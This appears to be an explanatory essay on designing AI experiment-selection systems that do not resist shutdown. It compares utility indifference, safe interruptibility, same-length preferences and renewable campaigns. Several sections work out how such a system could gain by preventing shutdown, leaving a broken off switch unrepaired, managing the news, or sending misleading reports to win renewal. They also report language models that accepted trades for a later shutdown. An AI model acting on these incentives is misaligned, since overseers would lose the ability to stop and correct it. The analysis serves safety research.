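The guardrail could reject test A if the designers counted damage to equipment as harm. But a fixed limit on risk does not suit every campaign, because the risk worth taking depends on how many rounds are available. Designers could instead subtract a penalty for the expected damage. At q = 0.5, one-step selection chooses B if the penalty for a breakage is more than about 0.91 bits. The penalty protects the instrument without making the system value later experiments.

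Penalizing damage does not make a system that uses one-step selection prepare for later experiments. It would still never check whether a meter is wired backwards, because it learns nothing from the check until it runs another experiment. The loss from not planning ahead can be large, as it was in the signal-finding task that Blau and colleagues studied.

Looking two experiments ahead would be a compromise. The system would check the wiring but have little reason to interfere with a shutdown. Suppose every round offers a test with two equally likely results, worth 1 bit, and people will stop the campaign after this round with probability s unless the system spends the round preventing it. Over two rounds, prevention yields 0 + 1 = 1 bit and testing yields an expected 1 + (1 − s) = 2 − s bits, which is never less. The system therefore gains nothing by giving up a round to prevent the shutdown.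 It would still gain s bits on average if it could prevent the shutdown without giving up a round.

### How tuning can bring back a long horizon

A program can look only one step ahead and still behave as if it valued later experiments. Suppose it gives each experiment the score

information gain − w × (chance that the experiment ends the campaign)

With w = 0, this is ordinary one-step selection. Suppose developers try many values of w and keep the one that yields the most information over whole campaigns. In the example with q = 0.5, they will choose a value above 0.91, because this raises the total from 2 bits to 2.25. The program still does no planning, but the tuning has made its choices reflect the value of later experiments.

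The laboratory may want this if campaigns end only when equipment breaks. But if people sometimes stop a campaign because an experiment alarms them, the same weight leads the program to avoid experiments that might prompt them to stop it. A neural network could learn to avoid such experiments without any explicit weight. A laboratory could also produce the effect by trying several programs and keeping the one whose campaigns yielded the most information.

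Tuning a system entirely inside a computer does not solve the problem. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that developers could in principle use reinforcement learning to tune a system's settings, because each run would still use only a fixed dataset and have no contact with the outside world. That prevents feedback from real events, but a program can also learn from simulated campaigns to value later experiments, as the policies that Blau and colleagues trained did.

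In their stricter 2026 rules, Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose between saved versions of the predictor by measuring their errors after deployment, and allow only measures based on the fixed data. Under a similar rule, developers would judge an experiment selector on individual experiments, not on the results of whole campaigns. They could also tune it on simulated campaigns in which equipment can break but nobody intervenes. That should teach it to look after instruments without teaching it to avoid shutdowns, although developers would need to test whether its caution about equipment carried over to shutdowns.

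### Compensating the system for a shutdown

Other proposals keep the long horizon, and one of Elliott Thornley's shutdown theorems shows why they have to change something else. Thorstad explains that, under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if nobody pressed its shutdown button will reliably act to stop people pressing it. He objects that a request to shut down could change what the agent prefers, either because the request warns of harm or because the agent cares about what people want. This objection does not help with a system that values only information, since its objective includes neither the harm nor people's wishes.

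Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, proposed a method called utility indifference, which adds a correction to the agent's objective when people shut it down. The correction makes the shutdown worth exactly as much as continuing. For an information seeker, the correction would be the continuation value. If people stop the eight-hypothesis campaign after the first even split, with probability s, the system gets credit for the 2 bits it would have gone on to learn:

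1 + (1 − s) × 2 + s × 2 = 3 bits

The total no longer depends on s. With three rounds, spending one on preventing the shutdown gives only 2 bits, so the system does better if it keeps testing. It also has no reason to cause a shutdown.

The correction has to be accurate. With a credit of only 1.5 bits, the system still loses half a bit when people stop it, while a credit of 2.5 bits gives it a gain of half a bit and a reason to seek shutdown. Estimates of continuation value can be poor, as Cheng and Huan found when their system learned to stop too early. The correction must also apply only to shutdowns. If the system also received it after breaking the equipment, test A would be worth 3 bits however risky it was.

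The choice of average also matters. Suppose a sample has an even chance of being contaminated. If it is contaminated, nothing remains to be learned. Otherwise 2 bits remain, so the continuation value is 1 bit. Suppose also that the designers set the correction to the amount the system expects to learn if people let it continue. The system could then arrange for people to test the sample and stop the campaign whenever it is contaminated. Every campaign that continues would have 2 bits left, so the correction would rise to 2 bits. The system's expected total would double, although nobody would have learned anything more about the hypotheses.

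Theorists call this "managing the news". Designers can avoid it by basing the correction on what the system would have learned from the same sample if the order to stop had not arrived. The system would have learned zero bits from a contaminated sample, so the average returns to 1 bit.

An indifferent system also has no reason to keep its off switch working. Nate Soares and colleagues set out a broader standard in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. As Thorstad summarises it, a system should accept shutdown, not manipulate its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. Utility indifference addresses the first condition but does little for the last two. If repairing the switch would mean gaining a hundredth of a bit less information, the system does better by its objective to leave it broken. If it writes a helper program to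 run some of the experiments, its objective gives it no reason to make sure people can stop the helper. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their conditions.

Compensation can also lead the system to make plans that serve the people who receive its results poorly. Suppose one test yields 1 bit of information and another yields 0.2, with a 50% chance of shutdown between them. The laboratory expects to learn 1.1 bits if the better test comes first and 0.7 if it comes second. The compensated system counts 1.2 bits for either order, so without discounting it has no reason to run the better test first.

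### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong consider a system that learns from experience while people sometimes take control of it. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch more valuable ones from outside. When it rains, people carry the robot back indoors, and it may learn to stay inside because its trips outside are often interrupted. They call a learning method safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what the system eventually learns to do.

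Whether a method is safely interruptible can depend on a detail of how it learns. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, estimates the value of an action by adding the reward it brings to the value of the best action available next. A related method called Sarsa instead uses the value of the action actually taken next, even if a person chose it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, though a simple change makes it so.

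Suppose that two experiments in a campaign, X and Y, would yield the same amount of information now. After X, the two remaining rounds are worth 2 bits, but half the time the staff use one of them for a calibration that yields no information, leaving 1 bit. After Y, nobody interferes, and the remaining rounds are worth 1.75 bits. Sarsa values the position after X at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits, so it learns to choose Y and avoid the interference. Q-learning values the same position at 2 bits because it assumes the system will make the best choice available, so it picks X. To learn that value, it needs enough rounds in which nobody interferes.

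This method suits temporary interruptions better than permanent shutdown. If people end the campaign for good, a learning program normally records that no reward follows, and Q-learning then learns to avoid shutdown as it would any other loss. The designers could discard the final step or replace the missing reward with an estimate of the continuation value, but the second option is equivalent to utility indifference and also requires accurate estimates.

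The result also concerns what a system learns from its own interruptions. A system that plans with a detailed model of the laboratory could still work out that the staff are about to stop it and that avoiding them would pay. Its designers can prevent this by having it plan as if people never intervene, while keeping the risk of accidents in the calculation:

value of choosing x = g(x) + γ × (1 − chance of breaking the equipment) × V′(x)

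With a 50% risk of breakage, this system chooses the safe test B, just as it would under the original formula, and gives up nothing to avoid a shutdown. However, it also cannot prepare for a shutdown, so it might begin a four-day growth test the afternoon before the laboratory closes.

### Comparing only campaigns of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens from the start until the agent is shut down. An information seeker with such preferences would prefer learning 3 bits in four rounds to learning 2 bits in four rounds, but would have no preference between a four-round and a one-round trajectory, however much it learned in each. Thornley proves that an agent with such preferences, if it also meets other conditions, will maximise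 its expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

This changes the example in which people may stop a four-round campaign after the first round. An ordinary campaign-level objective favours preventing the shutdown, even when the chance of it is small, because the system has a round to spare. Comparing the two actions separately for each length gives a different answer:

| Action in the first round | If shutdown comes after round one | If shutdown comes after round four |
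|---|---|---|
| Run an even split | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Prevent the shutdown | 0 bits | 3 bits |

Preventing the shutdown is worse for the short trajectory and no better for the long one, so the agent runs the test no matter how likely the shutdown is. If the agent could prevent the shutdown without giving up any information, the two options would tie, and the proposal would not rule out prevention.

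Whether such an agent looks after its equipment depends on how its designers measure length. Suppose again that test A has a 50% chance of breaking the instrument in a three-round campaign. If length means the number of results, a breakage shortens the trajectory. Test A then yields more information than B at every length possible under both tests, and the agent ignores the chance of a breakage. If length means the time until shutdown, the trajectory still lasts three rounds after a breakage, but the agent learns nothing in the last two. Test A is then worth 2 bits on average and B is worth 2.25, so the agent chooses B.

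Thornley's proposal concerns when shutdown happens, so it fits the second measure. But if the laboratory switches the agent off as soon as the instrument breaks, a breakage once again shortens the trajectory, and the agent loses its reason to be careful.

### Training agents to be neutral about length

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) tests a reward meant to produce this behaviour in simple agents that move around a grid. The agent plays the same grid many times and earns less for choosing a run length it has often chosen before. In a simplified version that multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each repeat, four runs of one length earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, while two runs of each of two lengths earn 3.8. The agent therefore learns to vary the length at random. It still earns more by doing well within each length, and agents in the experiments learned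 to do both.

Thorstad discusses a 2026 follow-up by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained neural-network agents to collect coins in grids with a button that delays shutdown. In unfamiliar grids, agents with an ordinary reward always settled on one length of run before shutdown. Agents with the new reward scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing two lengths equally often. They also collected 11% to 17% more of the coin value available for the length they chose than the ordinary-reward agents did.

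Cullen and colleagues then trained four language models on written choices about when to be shut down, and tested them on a kind of gamble that the training did not include. In one example, a model could accept a lower score at both possible shutdown times in return for a better chance of the later one, which raised its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent should refuse such an offer. Models with ordinary training accepted these offers in 86% to 98% of their answers, compared with 66% to 93% for models trained with the new reward. The new reward made a larger difference when there was less to gain from a later shutdown.

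These results show that training can weaken the preference for a later shutdown, even in situations that the training did not cover. But the models still accepted the offer in most of their answers on the main test, so they are far from being systems that never give something up to avoid being stopped. They were also tested on short written questions, not long tasks.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents give up benefits that people want them to pursue. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins. A neutral agent would press it only some of the time, even if the longer run offered a thousand coins. The measure of usefulness in these experiments does not count this loss because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length.

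Suppose the system can choose between a campaign of two rounds, in which it learns 2 bits, and one of twenty rounds, in which it learns 20. A neutral system that chooses each half the time learns 11 bits on average, when it could have learned 20.

Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful. The argument is strongest when people decide how long the campaign lasts, because the system then doesn't have to. It still has a reason to order reagents or repair a sensor, since these help it learn more in whatever time it has. A neutral system is less useful if the laboratory wants it to judge how long the work should take.

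### Fixed campaigns that people renew

A simpler safeguard is to give the system a fixed number of experiments and have people decide whether to authorise more. If the objective counts only the authorised experiments, the system has nothing to gain by continuing past the last one.

This limits the incentive to avoid shutdown but does not remove it, because people may want to stop the system before the campaign ends. In a campaign of fifty experiments that each yield 0.1 bits, the system loses 4 bits if it is stopped after the tenth experiment, but only 0.1 if it is stopped after the forty-ninth. The incentive disappears only when the campaign contains a single experiment, which is the same as one-step selection.

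Renewal can also bring back the long horizon. Suppose the next campaign would yield 5 bits of information and there is a 40% chance that people will approve it. If the objective counts the next campaign, an encouraging report that raises the chance to 70% is worth 1.5 bits to the system, even if the report is misleading. The objective therefore has to start afresh with each campaign and give no credit for renewal. Developers must also avoid tuning the system on its results over several campaigns, because that could teach it to seek renewal anyway.

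The system still has no reason to protect the equipment during the last experiment of each campaign. The laboratory can penalize damage, as with one-step selection, or require approval for any risky experiment near the end of a campaign.

Short campaigns work well with the methods that make a system indifferent to shutdown, because a correction for the loss of two or three experiments is easier to estimate than one for years of research, and an error in it has less effect. However, the system cannot plan across a renewal, so it would not spend the last rounds of one campaign preparing for the next.

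### Charging for each experiment

Subtracting a penalty for each experiment makes a system stop by itself when it expects further results to be worth less than the penalty, as in optimal stopping. This is most useful when the question has no natural end. For example, flipping a coin of unknown bias yields unlimited information, but with a penalty of 0.01 bits per flip, the system would stop before the hundredth flip. The penalty makes its continuation value finite, and that value is zero once the system has stopped.

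Until that point, the penalty only reduces the incentive to avoid shutdown. If each test in the eight-hypothesis campaign carries a penalty of 0.6 bits, the two tests after the first have a net value of 0.8 bits instead of 2. A 50% chance of shutdown then lowers the system's expected value by 0.4 bits instead of 1. Raising the penalty to 1 bit per test would remove this loss, but the system would then have no reason to run even the first test.
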